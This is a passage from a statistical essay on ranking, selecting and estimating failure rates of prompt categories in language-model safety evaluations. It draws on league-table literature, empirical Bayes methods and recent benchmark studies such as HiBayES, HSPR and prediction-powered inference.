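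Ranking by posterior mean suits developers whose benefit is proportional to the number of failures they prevent. Fixing A completely would prevent an expected 9.3 failures per 100 prompts, compared with 8.6 for B. B's greater uncertainty doesn't affect this comparison, because the chance of preventing more failures than expected balances the chance of preventing fewer.

Someone who has to publish a full list may want every category's rank to be as accurate as possible. If $R_i$ is the true rank of category $i$, with 1 for the worst, its expected value given the results $x$ is

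$$\operatorname{E}[R_i \mid x] = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \Pr(p_j > p_i \mid x).$$

Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, trace this criterion to Nan Laird and Thomas Louis, who considered the sum of the squared errors in the ranks. The expected rank minimises the average of that sum. Expected ranks are pulled toward the middle of the list, just as shrunken rates are pulled toward the mean. A comes first, but its expected rank is 6.3 because even the leading candidate for worst category is probably not the worst.

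A developer with a rule such as "no category may fail more than 15% of the time" needs to know the probability that each category breaks the rule. Ranking by that probability gives different orders for different limits. A is more likely than B to exceed any limit below about 12%, but less likely to exceed a higher one. With a limit of 3%, even D ranks above B (98% against 92%), because D's 400 prompts make it nearly certain that its rate, though ordinary, is above 3%.

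Gu and Koenker warn against low limits for this reason when the aim is to find the worst categories. In one of their examples, ranking by the chance of an above-zero value found 39% of the members of the top 5%, while ranking by the chance of belonging to the top 5% found 69%, with the same cap on false selections. Ranking by p-value has a similar fault. In a simulation based on teachers in Los Angeles, 47% of the teachers listed as the worst 5% by p-value didn't belong there, compared with 22% when the list was ranked by the raw estimates.

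If a team has time to audit four categories, it should choose those with the highest chances of being among the worst four, because this maximises the expected number of correct choices. If it can audit only one and wants the best chance of picking the worst, it should choose B, whose chance of being the worst is only 11% but still higher than A's.

Ranking categories by upper bound shows where the results leave the most room for a serious problem, so it can help decide which categories need more prompts. It puts C above D even though C had no failures. Exact bounds from each category's own data also put B above A by upper bound (51% against 22%). The lower bound shows how strong the evidence is that a category is bad, and ranking by the exact lower bounds puts A above B (5.4% against 3.7%).

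### League tables of schools, hospitals and surgeons

In the 1990s, British officials published performance figures for schools and hospitals, and the press turned them into league tables. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, argued that such tables should show the uncertainty of each rank. To compute it, they simulated a plausible true rate for every institution, ranked the institutions by these rates, and repeated this 5,000 times. An institution's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks. In the running example, A's interval would be about 1 to 18 and B's about 1 to 27, out of 40.

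The intervals were wide for real institutions too. New York State had published the death rates of named heart surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter analysed 17 of these surgeons, whose adjusted rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%. Yet when they estimated each surgeon's rate separately, they could confidently place only five of the 17 in the top or bottom half of the list. With a multilevel model, they could confidently place only two surgeons in the bottom half.

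Critics of the New York programme pointed out that 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in one year. They blamed the way the programme adjusted for how ill the patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable when ranking people who perform broadly alike.

It may seem odd that the multilevel model made the ranks less certain, since it made the estimates more accurate. Suppose two categories have the same sampling error $\sigma$ and their direct estimates differ by $d$. Measured in standard errors, the gap is $d/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$. Shrinkage multiplies the gap by the weight $w$ on each category's own data, but multiplies the standard error only by $\sqrt{w}$, so the gap becomes

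$$\frac{w\,d}{\sqrt{2w}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{w}\;\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

For ten-prompt categories in the running example, $w$ is 0.29, and the gap relative to its error is 54% of what it was before shrinkage. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate partly by pulling them closer together, which also makes their order harder to determine.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also used examination results for 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier results. Even with these larger samples, about two-thirds of all possible pairs among 75 randomly chosen institutions were too close to separate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that such rankings can help to pick out extreme institutions for further study but can't support a definite judgement on any one of them.

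Other medical statisticians reached similar conclusions. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998), Marshall and Spiegelhalter called institutional ranks extremely unreliable and warned that small institutions could receive undeserved blame or credit. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* (1998) covered 2,671 infants in nine British units over seven years. The units' intervals for mortality were wide and overlapped in every annual table.

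Deely and Smith (1998) still saw a use for ranking. In *Quantitative Refinements for Comparisons of Institutional Performance*, they responded to Goldstein and Spiegelhalter by defining two ranking criteria for people who have to make decisions from league tables.

### Selection with a limit on false discoveries

Gu and Koenker treat the choice of the worst categories as a *compound decision*, meaning many similar decisions that the analyst judges by their total result. Let $\theta_\alpha$ be the failure rate that only a share $\alpha$ of categories exceed. For each category, the analyst computes the posterior probability of being in this worst group:

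$$v_i = \Pr(p_i \ge \theta_\alpha \mid x).$$

The aim is to miss as few members of the worst group as possible, under two limits. The list may include at most a share $\alpha$ of all categories, and at most a share $\gamma$ of the list may be false discoveries on average. The solution is to add categories in order of $v_i$ until the list is full or the next one would break the condition

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(1-v_i) \le \gamma,$$

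where $S$ is the list and $|S|$ its length.

In the running example, the worst tenth of categories have true rates above 9.1%. Category A has a 48% probability of being in this group, and B has a 39% probability. If the evaluators allow 20% false discoveries, they can't list even A alone, because it has a 52% chance of not belonging. To be listed alone, a category with ten prompts needs at least four failures, and one with 50 prompts needs at least nine. The limit applies to the average chance of not belonging across the list, so a doubtful category could be included alongside a few near-certain ones.

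Without such a limit, lists of the worst contain many mistakes. Gu and Koenker calculated the share of those selected as the top tenth that don't belong there, assuming that the true values and the errors are both normally distributed and that the analyst knows both distributions exactly. The share is 53% if the two have equal variance, and 30% if the true values have five times the variance of the errors. In the running example, the true rates have twice the variance of the errors with 50 prompts per category, and 0.4 times the variance with ten. Selection is easier when the true values have heavy tails, because the extreme ones stand out more.

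They then applied the method to American dialysis centres, which treat people with kidney failure. The usual measure of a centre is its observed number of deaths divided by the number expected for its patients. The square root of this ratio has a variance of about $1/(4m)$, where $m$ is the expected number of deaths, so small centres have noisier results. The data covered 3,230 centres, enough to estimate the distribution of true values without assuming it is normal.

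| List, 2004–2006 | Ranked by raw ratio | Ranked by posterior mean | Ranked by $v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mortality, 4% of centres | 54.5% false | 51.7% false | 51.7% false |
| Highest mortality, 20% of centres | 40.6% false | 39.8% false | 39.7% false |

The choice of criterion made little difference, but limiting the expected share of errors on the list made much more. The official ratings give the top grade to 22% of centres, which would be 711 centres here. Gu and Koenker estimate that 43% of the centres on a list that long wouldn't deserve the grade, whether they are ranked by their own estimates or by ordinary shrinkage. Limiting that share to 20% shortens the list to 230 centres.

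These error rates are estimates from the fitted distribution, not counts of known mistakes. Changes in the grades over time also support the warning. When Gu and Koenker graded the centres on successive three-year periods, only 44% of those with an A kept it in the next period, and only 33% of those with an F got another F. Some centres may really have changed, so noise may not explain all of these differences.

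With 40 categories instead of 3,230 centres, the expected share of false discoveries would depend heavily on the assumed prior, especially when selecting only the worst one or two.

### Confidence sets for ranks

Statisticians who don't want to assume a prior can compute the range of ranks from comparisons between pairs of categories. Suppose they have intervals for the differences between all pairs that are right simultaneously with 95% confidence. If these show that $a$ categories are worse than category $i$ and $b$ are better, then $i$ has a rank between

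$$1 + a \quad\text{and}\quad K - b.$$

All 40 ranges hold at once with at least 95% confidence. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm (2020) proposed resampling methods for constructing such confidence sets.

The sets are often wide because there are many pairs. Forty categories form 780 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction for all of them, two observed rates must differ by about four standard errors. With 50 prompts per category and true rates near 4%, that is about 16 percentage points. Few pairs in the running example would differ by that much, so most categories would have a range of ranks close to 1 to 40. With 400 prompts per category, the required gap is still 5.5 points. Evaluators who want the rank of only one category, chosen in advance, need 39 comparisons, which lowers the required gap with 50 prompts to 13 points.

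Ties make narrow ranges of ranks hard to justify. If all 40 categories had the same true rate, each could have any rank, and only the full range from 1 to 40 would be right. In *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle*, Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues (2017) define the rank of a tied category as the set of every position it could hold. They note that bootstrap intervals for ranks handle ties and near-ties badly, and that Bayesian methods usually assume a continuous prior, which gives exact ties a probability of zero.

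Their own method tests every possible order, including those with ties. Three categories have 13 possible orders: six without ties, six with one pair tied, and one with all three equal. Because exactly one of the 13 is true, the analyst can test each at the 5% level and have at most a 5% chance of rejecting the true one, without correcting for multiple tests. A category's confidence set runs from its best to its worst rank among the orders the tests don't reject.

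The number of possible orders grows extremely fast, but Al Mohamad and colleagues found shortcuts that make the calculation feasible for at least 50 institutions. Their test combines small differences within a group, while Tukey's test, the standard method for comparing all pairs, relies on a large difference between two members. In their simulations, the new test seemed to do better when the true values were close together or the data were noisy, but neither test was best in every case. Both assume normal errors with known variances, which fits poorly when the data for a category are two failures in ten prompts.

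### Grades instead of ranks

If the rates are too uncertain to rank all 40 categories separately, evaluators can sort the categories into a few grades. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) did this in a report card on racial discrimination by large American employers, weighing how informative the grades were against how often they would put employers in the wrong order.

A simple scoring rule shows how such a trade-off works. For each pair of categories, a wrong order costs 1, a right order earns $\lambda$, and giving both the same grade scores 0. If $\pi$ is the posterior probability that the first category is worse, ranking it worse has a positive expected score when

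$$\lambda\pi - (1-\pi) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the evaluators should put two categories in different grades only if they are at least 80% sure which is worse. In the running example, A is worse than B with a probability of 58%, B is worse than D with a probability of 76%, and A is worse than D with a probability of 91%. B should therefore share a grade with both A and D, but A and D should have different grades. No grading can satisfy all three conditions, so the evaluators have to compare the total scores of whole gradings. The best grading puts A and B in the worst grade, D in the middle and C in the best.

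By contrast, when grades are fixed in advance as percentages, like those of the dialysis centres, each grade gets a set number of institutions even when the data can't distinguish those institutions from others.

Often the evaluators don't need an order at all, only a decision on each category. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, study the case where selecting unit $i$ brings a benefit equal to its true value and has a known cost $k_i$. If developers repair every category whose direct estimate is above some threshold $\delta_i$, their average gain is

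$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(\hat p_i > \delta_i)\,(p_i - k_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 for the selected categories and 0 for the rest. When the prior is right, the best rule is to select every category with a posterior mean above its cost. For a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, this means a threshold of

$$\delta_i = k_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\tau^2}(k_i - \mu).$$

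Suppose a repair is worth the effort if the true rate is above 8%. The average rate is 4%, and with ten prompts the noise variance is 2.5 times the between-category variance, so the observed rate must exceed 8 + 2.5 × (8 − 4) = 18%. The threshold falls to 10% with 50 prompts and 8.25% with 400. A and B both qualify for repair, so their order doesn't matter. Failures may do more harm in some categories, and developers could set a lower threshold for those.

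Chen and colleagues' main contribution is a way to check such a rule without trusting the prior. Adding up the apparent gain, $\hat p_i - k_i$, over the selected categories would overstate the benefit because of the winner's curse, so they subtract a correction. The correction is largest for estimates near the threshold, where noise is most likely to decide the selection. The analyst can then choose the rule with the largest estimated gain, even if the model that suggested the rules is wrong.

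No exactly unbiased estimate of the gain exists, so the method replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth one, which introduces a small bias. Its guarantees apply when the number of units is large and the estimates are close to normal, so they may help little with 40 categories, some of which have only ten prompts.

### Replies to the charges of arbitrariness and emptiness

Critics can object that pooled rankings are arbitrary, because A ranks above B by posterior mean only if the prior counts for more than about 17 prompts, and a different criterion can reverse the order again. Ranking by posterior mean also favours large categories for the top places, as Gelman and Price found in simulated counties.

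Defenders of pooling reply that the ranking criterion should depend on the decision. A team that wants to prevent the most failures and one that must enforce a 15% limit should rank categories differently, because different mistakes matter to them. Ranking by raw rate is also a choice, and it favours small categories. This is a good defence of using several criteria, but it doesn't answer the objection about the prior, so evaluators should also report whether the order changes under other plausible priors.

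One objection to confidence sets for ranks is that they are uninformative, since a range of 1 to 40 rules out nothing when there are 40 categories. Statisticians who prefer them can answer that the data don't establish the order readers want, and that publishing a ranked list would encourage readers to believe that order anyway. Evaluators can still report which categories have rates above a stated limit, or write more prompts for the few categories whose order matters.

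Even when the range of ranks is wide, choosing by the estimates is better than choosing at random. Gu and Koenker cite a 1950 proof by Raghu Raj Bahadur that, for normal populations with equal variances and sample sizes, someone who wants the population with the highest mean should always choose the one with the highest sample mean. Testing first for a significant difference, and spreading the choice over several populations if the test finds none, gives a worse result on average. By the same logic, developers who can repair only one category and want to prevent the most failures should choose A, even though A has only a 58% chance of being worse than B. But if they announced that A was the worst of the 40 categories, they would have a 9% chance of being right.

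## What these methods have done in tests of language models

Evaluators of language models often send the same prompt many times, write several versions of one attack, and have another model mark the replies, whereas survey interviewers usually ask each person a question once and record the answer. Results from repeated prompts and similar attacks are not independent, and the marking model sometimes makes mistakes. Both problems make the binomial formulas behind separate and pooled estimates less reliable.

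### Repeated replies, near-duplicates and judges

Suppose a category has $g$ prompts and the evaluators generate $m$ replies to each. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $r$ the correlation between two results from the same prompt. The sum of the $m$ results from one prompt has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

If the results were independent, only $m\sigma^2$ would remain. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of results by it gives the effective sample size:

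$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{gm}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With ten prompts ($g = 10$), 25 replies to each and a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the design effect is 15.4. The 250 replies contain about as much information about the category as single replies to 16 independent prompts, so the 240 extra replies add about as much as six new prompts would. Even unlimited repeats couldn't raise the equivalent number of prompts above $g/r$, or about 17. If the model always passes or always fails on any given prompt, $r$ is 1 and repeats add nothing.

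The formula also covers near-duplicate prompts, with $m$ as the number of versions of each attack. Suppose the 50 prompts in category A are ten attacks in five versions each, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, and the standard error of A's 12% rises from 4.6 to 8 points. The uncertainty can increase more when there are no failures. If C's ten prompts are two attacks in five versions each, and all versions of an attack give the same result, the ten passes amount to only two independent ones, and C's exact upper bound is 78% instead of 26%.

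Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for such clusters in 15 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters. Every value was above 0.6. The three parts of HarmBench scored 0.61 to 0.66, while one set of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models, scored 0.88.

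Judges cause a different kind of error. If a judge catches a share $s$ of true failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable replies, the expected observed rate is

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

If the judge flags $s = 90\%$ of failures and wrongly flags $f = 3\%$ of acceptable replies, a true failure rate of 4% becomes an observed rate of 6.5%, and nearly half of the flagged replies are false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of acceptable replies in a category full of fiction, the same true rate becomes an observed rate of 13% there. Sampling more replies doesn't correct this error, and a multilevel model treats it as a real difference between categories. A judge may also mark the same reply differently on different occasions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimated rate then describes the model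 and judge together, not the model alone.

### HiBayES: pooling across benchmarks and domains

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a multilevel framework for evaluation data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, distinguish five levels: repeated attempts, items, subdomains, domains and the models under test. In their examples, a subdomain is a single benchmark, such as the programming test DS-1000, and a domain is a broader skill such as coding. The number of correct answers in a subdomain follows a binomial distribution, and the log-odds of a correct answer build up from level to level:

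$$\begin{aligned}
\text{model}_i &= \mu + \sigma_{\text{model}}\, z_i,\\
\text{domain}_{ij} &= \text{model}_i + \sigma_{\text{domain}}\, z_{ij},\\
\text{subdomain}_{ijk} &= \text{domain}_{ij} + \sigma_{\text{subdomain}}\, z_{ijk}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each $z$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The $\sigma$ terms control how much the members of a level can differ, and the analysis estimates them with the other parameters. The estimate for a subdomain with little data therefore shrinks toward that of its domain, and a domain's estimate shrinks toward its model's overall level.

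The first example uses a simpler version to summarise how Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Reasoning has over five times as many items, so it dominates the raw overall average, which is about 78% on these figures. HiBayES estimated the overall score at roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domains. Most of the difference comes from giving the domains equal weight, which an analyst could also do by averaging the two percentages. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge this option but argue that the simple average wouldn't have a reliable standard error.

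The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Pooling changed little, and the pooled estimates were close to the raw means and showed the same differences as ordinary t-tests. On DS-1000, the intervals were 34% to 40% for one model and 47% to 53% for the other. Even the smallest of the four benchmarks had 257 items, so shrinkage had little noise to remove.

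These examples are little evidence of how the methods would perform on ten-prompt categories, where the priors would matter much more. In the second example, Luettgau and colleagues gave each $\sigma$ a prior that puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Thousands of items can outweigh such a prior, but 40 categories of ten prompts usually can't. The Beta(1, 24) prior of the running example corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 on this scale. With an average rate of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.2, B's shrunken estimate would be 4.3%, half the 8.6% under Beta(1, 24). Evaluators who copied these settings for small safety categories would remove nearly all the differences between the categories' estimates. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis, which would reveal the problem.

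The third example is closest to a small-sample evaluation. It uses GAIA, a test of AI assistants, with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty and about ten attempts per task in each setting. The 11,650 results came from o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so $r$ was close to 1. A plain binomial model fits such data poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

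According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page, the beta-binomial model fitted the results better than the binomial one, and more reasoning effort improved some models' scores. The measure of fit was WAIC, which uses the existing data to estimate how well a statistical model would predict new data. None of the three examples compares pooled rates with results from a larger sample, so they show how to use the method but don't test whether it makes estimates more accurate.

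Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Applying this rule to small categories would be risky, because the less data a category has, the more easily it meets this condition. For example, C and D would count as equivalent because D's interval of about 3% to 7% lies inside C's, which runs from zero to 24% with a uniform prior, but C's true rate could still be several times D's.

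### Clustering prompts by their embeddings

HiBayES relies on labels that say which items belong together. Llewellyn and colleagues infer the groups from the text of the prompts. For each possible number of clusters, they merge the prompts with the most similar embeddings until that many clusters remain. They assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, with a uniform prior. They then weight each number of clusters by how probable the observed results are under it, and average the cluster rates, counting each cluster equally.

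The equal weights can change a score considerably. Suppose 20 of A's 50 prompts are versions of one attack and account for five of the six failures, and the other 30 are unrelated to one another. The raw failure rate is 12%. If the 20 versions count as a single cluster with a failure rate of 25%, the average over all 31 clusters is 4%. Which figure is better depends on whether there are 20 versions because the attack is common in real use or because versions of it were easy to write.

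Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, with four sets of Garak attacks and 25 replies to each prompt. The method reduced the error in predicting results for withheld prompts by 4% to 73%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set of attacks, the models' raw scores were 31% and 21%, but with clustering they were 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled clusters, they were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order.

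This is good evidence that near-duplicates distort scores, but the test favoured clustering. Llewellyn and colleagues used the hand-made labels to spread each cluster across the training and test sets, so most test prompts probably closely resembled some training prompts. The test doesn't show how well the method predicts a new kind of attack.

Many of the intervals became narrower, although having fewer independent samples should make them wider. For Mamba-2.8B on the attacks just described, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The narrower interval accounts for uncertainty about the success rates of the clusters in the benchmark, but not about which other clusters the benchmark could have included. It is therefore too narrow to support a claim about a whole category, including prompts outside the benchmark.

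The uniform prior causes another problem when failures are rare, because the model doesn't shrink the clusters' estimates toward one another. A cluster of one prompt with no failures in 25 replies gets an estimated failure rate of 1/27, or 3.7%. In the tests on JavaScript package names, Mamba-2.8B had a raw score of 4%, which the uniform prior raised to 7% when each prompt formed its own cluster. Clustering the prompts lowered it to 5%. A prior shared by all clusters would probably have avoided most of the increase.

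### Two tests of whether the hierarchy helps

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, ran a more direct test because they could compare their estimates with known answers. They aimed to predict a software agent's score on a whole benchmark from only a tenth of its tasks. Their data came from four versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software projects, and covered 133 agent configurations with complete results.

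HSPR uses the results of earlier agents to estimate how hard each task is. Tasks with identical pass/fail records among those agents form a group. For a new agent, each group's success rate comes from a beta distribution centred on a prediction from the agent's general ability, so one result also changes the estimates for other tasks in its group. If $S$ is the full score and $Y_g$ the result of an untested task in group $g$, testing that task is expected to reduce the variance of $S$ by

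$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S, Y_g)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Y_g)}.$$

In most of the runs, HSPR chose each new task from the group with the largest expected reduction.

The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 2.48 for the next-best method. Chen and colleagues then removed the uncertainty about group rates, so that each group's rate had to equal the prediction. The table shows the effect in percentage points.

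| Benchmark | Tasks | Average tasks per group | Error with uncertain group rates | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 300 | 1.5 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Verified | 500 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Full | 2,294 | 8.3 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
| Pro | 730 | 3.3 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Average | | | 1.66 | 1.81 |

The average difference is 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.30, so it could be zero. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Full benchmark, which has the largest groups. Much of the improvement on Full came from choosing better tasks. When both versions used the same tasks, the group rates reduced the error on Full by only 0.18 points and made almost no difference elsewhere.

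The version without uncertain group rates still pools information through the agent's general ability, so the comparison tests only an extra layer, not pooling as a whole. With randomly chosen tasks, the raw success rate had an average error of 4.5 points across the four benchmarks, compared with 3.1 for HSPR's statistical model. Letting HSPR choose the tasks reduced that to 1.7. The earlier agents' results and the choice of tasks therefore mattered much more than the extra layer. Evaluators who have results from previous models could benefit in the same way, although HSPR predicts whole-benchmark scores, where errors in different groups can cancel.

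A simpler method competed in AIMS, a 2026 contest to predict whether an AI system will succeed on a benchmark item after seeing between 0 and 31 of its results on that benchmark. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an entry that uses only a beta prior worth two observations. After $s$ successes in $n$ results, it predicts

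$$\frac{2m+s}{2+n},$$

where $m$ is the prior's average. For some systems, this average comes from the same system's results on other benchmarks, and for the rest it comes from all systems together.

The contest measures the squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, averaged over different amounts of data. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The entry scored 0.188 in its only official run. On a public set of 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, Ergun and colleagues could compare different priors:

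| Prior's average | Prior's weight in observations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier results | 0.5 | 0.208 |
| From earlier results | 2 | 0.200 |
| From earlier results | 8 | 0.209 |
| From earlier results | 32 | 0.229 |
| 50% for every pair | 2 | 0.200 |

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which has an average of 50% and a weight of two, did as well as the prior averages estimated from 17.7 million earlier results. But this was a weak test of learning a prior, because 46 of the 79 pairs had no average of their own and used the general average of 50.7%.

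The best prior weight, two observations, also shouldn't be carried over to safety categories. Success rates on different benchmarks can lie anywhere between zero and 100%, so one benchmark's rate is little help in estimating another's, and a weak prior is best. Failure rates that cluster around 4% justify a stronger prior. Ergun and colleagues chose the weight after repeated tests on the same public data, and they didn't check whether the model's intervals contain the true rates as often as they should.

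### A few human labels and many machine labels

A way to correct an unreliable judge is to have people label some of the replies. Let $\bar Y$ be the failure rate according to the human labels, $\bar Z$ the judge's rate on the same replies and $\tilde Z$ the judge's rate on a much larger set of other replies. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them as

$$\hat p = \bar Y + \lambda(\tilde Z - \bar Z).$$

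The judge's false alarms raise $\tilde Z$ and $\bar Z$ equally on average, so they cancel. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method. A later version, called power tuning, chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance.

In the category full of fiction, the true failure rate is 4%, but the judge flags about 13% of replies. Suppose people find two failures in 50 replies (4%), and the judge flags six of the same 50 (12%) and 132 of 1,000 others (13.2%). With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 4 + 13.2 − 12 = 5.2%, but the judge's many false alarms give it more than twice the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 4.3% with 20% less variance than the human labels alone, the same reduction as 13 more human labels would give. When failures are rare, even a judge that is right 90% of the time can't replace many human labels.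 If the judge's false-alarm rate were 3%, the variance would fall by 46%.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, add a step for estimating many averages at once. They calculate the tuned estimate for each category and shrink it toward the judge's rate there. If $\tilde\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the tuned estimate for category $i$, its weight is

$$\frac{\omega}{\omega+\tilde\sigma_i^2}.$$

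This has the same form as the weight in the Fay–Herriot model, with the judge's rate as the prediction. All categories share the setting $\omega$, which the method chooses by minimising an estimate of the total squared error. The usual formula for estimating that error assumes that each category's estimate is independent of the value it is shrunk toward. Here both contain the judge's rate on the larger set, so Li and Ignatiadis derived a version that allows for the correlation.

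The paper doesn't test the method on failure rates of language models. One of its tests used Amazon reviews, with predictions from BERT, an early language model, both with and without extra training for the task. Repeated trials each used 20% of the labels and compared the resulting estimates with averages from the full data. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Estimate | BERT without extra training | BERT with extra training |
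|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Predictions alone | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| Tuned combination | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Tuned combination, shrunk toward a common mean | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Tuned combination, shrunk toward the predictions | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Shrinking toward the predictions was best in both cases. Most of the improvement came from correcting the predictions with labels when they were weaker, but shrinkage contributed much more when they were better. The correction should come first, as Li and Ignatiadis showed in a simulation with a poor predictor. Shrinking the label averages directly toward the poor predictions gave an error 21% larger than using labels alone, while the full method, which corrects the predictions first, gave an error 21% smaller.

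The method reduces error on average, but it can increase error for individual categories. With the weaker predictions, the final estimate was no closer to the truth than the labels alone for 29% of the averages being estimated. The proof that the method beats its alternatives also applies to the average error as the number of categories grows. Because $\omega$ reflects the judge's overall accuracy, it does little to limit the error in a category where the judge is unusually inaccurate.

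When people find no failures in a category, evaluators need to calculate the variance from a pooled or predicted rate, as with the Fay–Herriot model. If they used the sample variance, the estimate would be 0% even if the judge flagged many of the other replies.

### The worst prompt, and prompts that haven't failed yet

Kher and colleagues studied individual prompts instead of categories. They generated several replies to each prompt and gave each prompt's success rate its own beta prior. To estimate the lowest success rate among the prompts, they simulated rates from the posteriors. Analysts can estimate the highest true failure rate among categories in the same way, but the prompts here don't share a prior.

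One of their tests gave gpt-4o-mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They concluded with 90% probability that there is at least one request that the model refuses less than 2% of the time. The test measured refusal, so the result doesn't by itself show that the model's answers were harmful. Their main results also don't include a retest of the worst prompt with new replies.

Giving each prompt an independent prior is risky for this kind of estimate. Suppose a model gives ten replies to each of 100 prompts and never fails. With a uniform prior, each prompt's failure rate has a posterior of Beta(1, 11). If one rate is drawn for each prompt, the highest has a median of 36%, despite there being no failures in 1,000 replies. With 50 replies per prompt, the median is still 9%. The JailbreakBench result is more reliable because a refusal rate near zero requires a prompt that the model hardly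 ever refused in the test. But an estimate of the worst failure rate among prompts that always passed would come almost entirely from the prior. Kher and colleagues list a hierarchical model as future work, which would help here by using the other 99 prompts as evidence that high failure rates are rare.

Their other tests show how misleading a single run can be. On 27 GAIA questions, a small GPT-5.4 model with web search answered 17 correctly in one run. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six. On 15 household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld, the model failed four in one run, but it solved two of those four in at least ten of 15 attempts. Developers who worked equally on all four would have spent half their effort on tasks the model could usually do.

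Kher and colleagues also use the posteriors to decide which prompt to test next. They want to estimate how many prompts have a success rate above some threshold, so they choose the prompt expected to reduce the variance of that number the most. On GAIA and ALFWorld, this took 43% to 44% fewer replies than testing all prompts equally often. On JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%, it took no fewer replies, because the model refused most requests nearly every time and confirming a rate above 95% took many replies for each of those prompts. With thresholds of 80% or less, it took 54% to 84% fewer.

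To choose among prompts that have never failed, evaluators need information beyond those prompts' own results, such as results from similar prompts. Two prompts with the same prior that have both passed ten times also have the same posterior. But suppose the near-duplicates of one prompt fail about 30% of the time and those of the other about 1%, and evaluators give this evidence the weight of ten replies. The priors are then Beta(3, 7) and Beta(0.1, 9.9). After ten passes each, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten replies is 73% for the first prompt and 4% for the second, so the first should get the extra tests.

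Earlier models' results can help in the same way, but evaluators shouldn't use them to rule out a prompt. In the SWE-bench Full data of Chen and colleagues, 41% of the tasks were unsolved by any earlier agent, yet new agents solved 1.8% of these on average. HSPR ran 13% of its tests on such tasks when it treated group rates as uncertain, and 0.2% when it didn't. A new model may likewise fail on a prompt that no earlier model failed on, and evaluators will only find out if they keep testing some of these prompts.

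### Which rates the studies estimated

Only one of these studies estimates rates for categories within a language model's results.

| Study | What it estimates | What it compares the estimates with |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Rates for models, domains and subdomains | Raw means |
| Llewellyn and colleagues | One rate per set of prompts, built from clusters | Results on withheld prompts |
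| Chen and colleagues | Whole-benchmark scores | Complete results for 133 agents |
| Ergun and colleagues | One rate per pair of system and benchmark | Results on withheld items |
| Li and Ignatiadis | Many averages at once, in other kinds of data | Averages from the full data |
| Kher and colleagues | A rate for each prompt | Posteriors from more replies |

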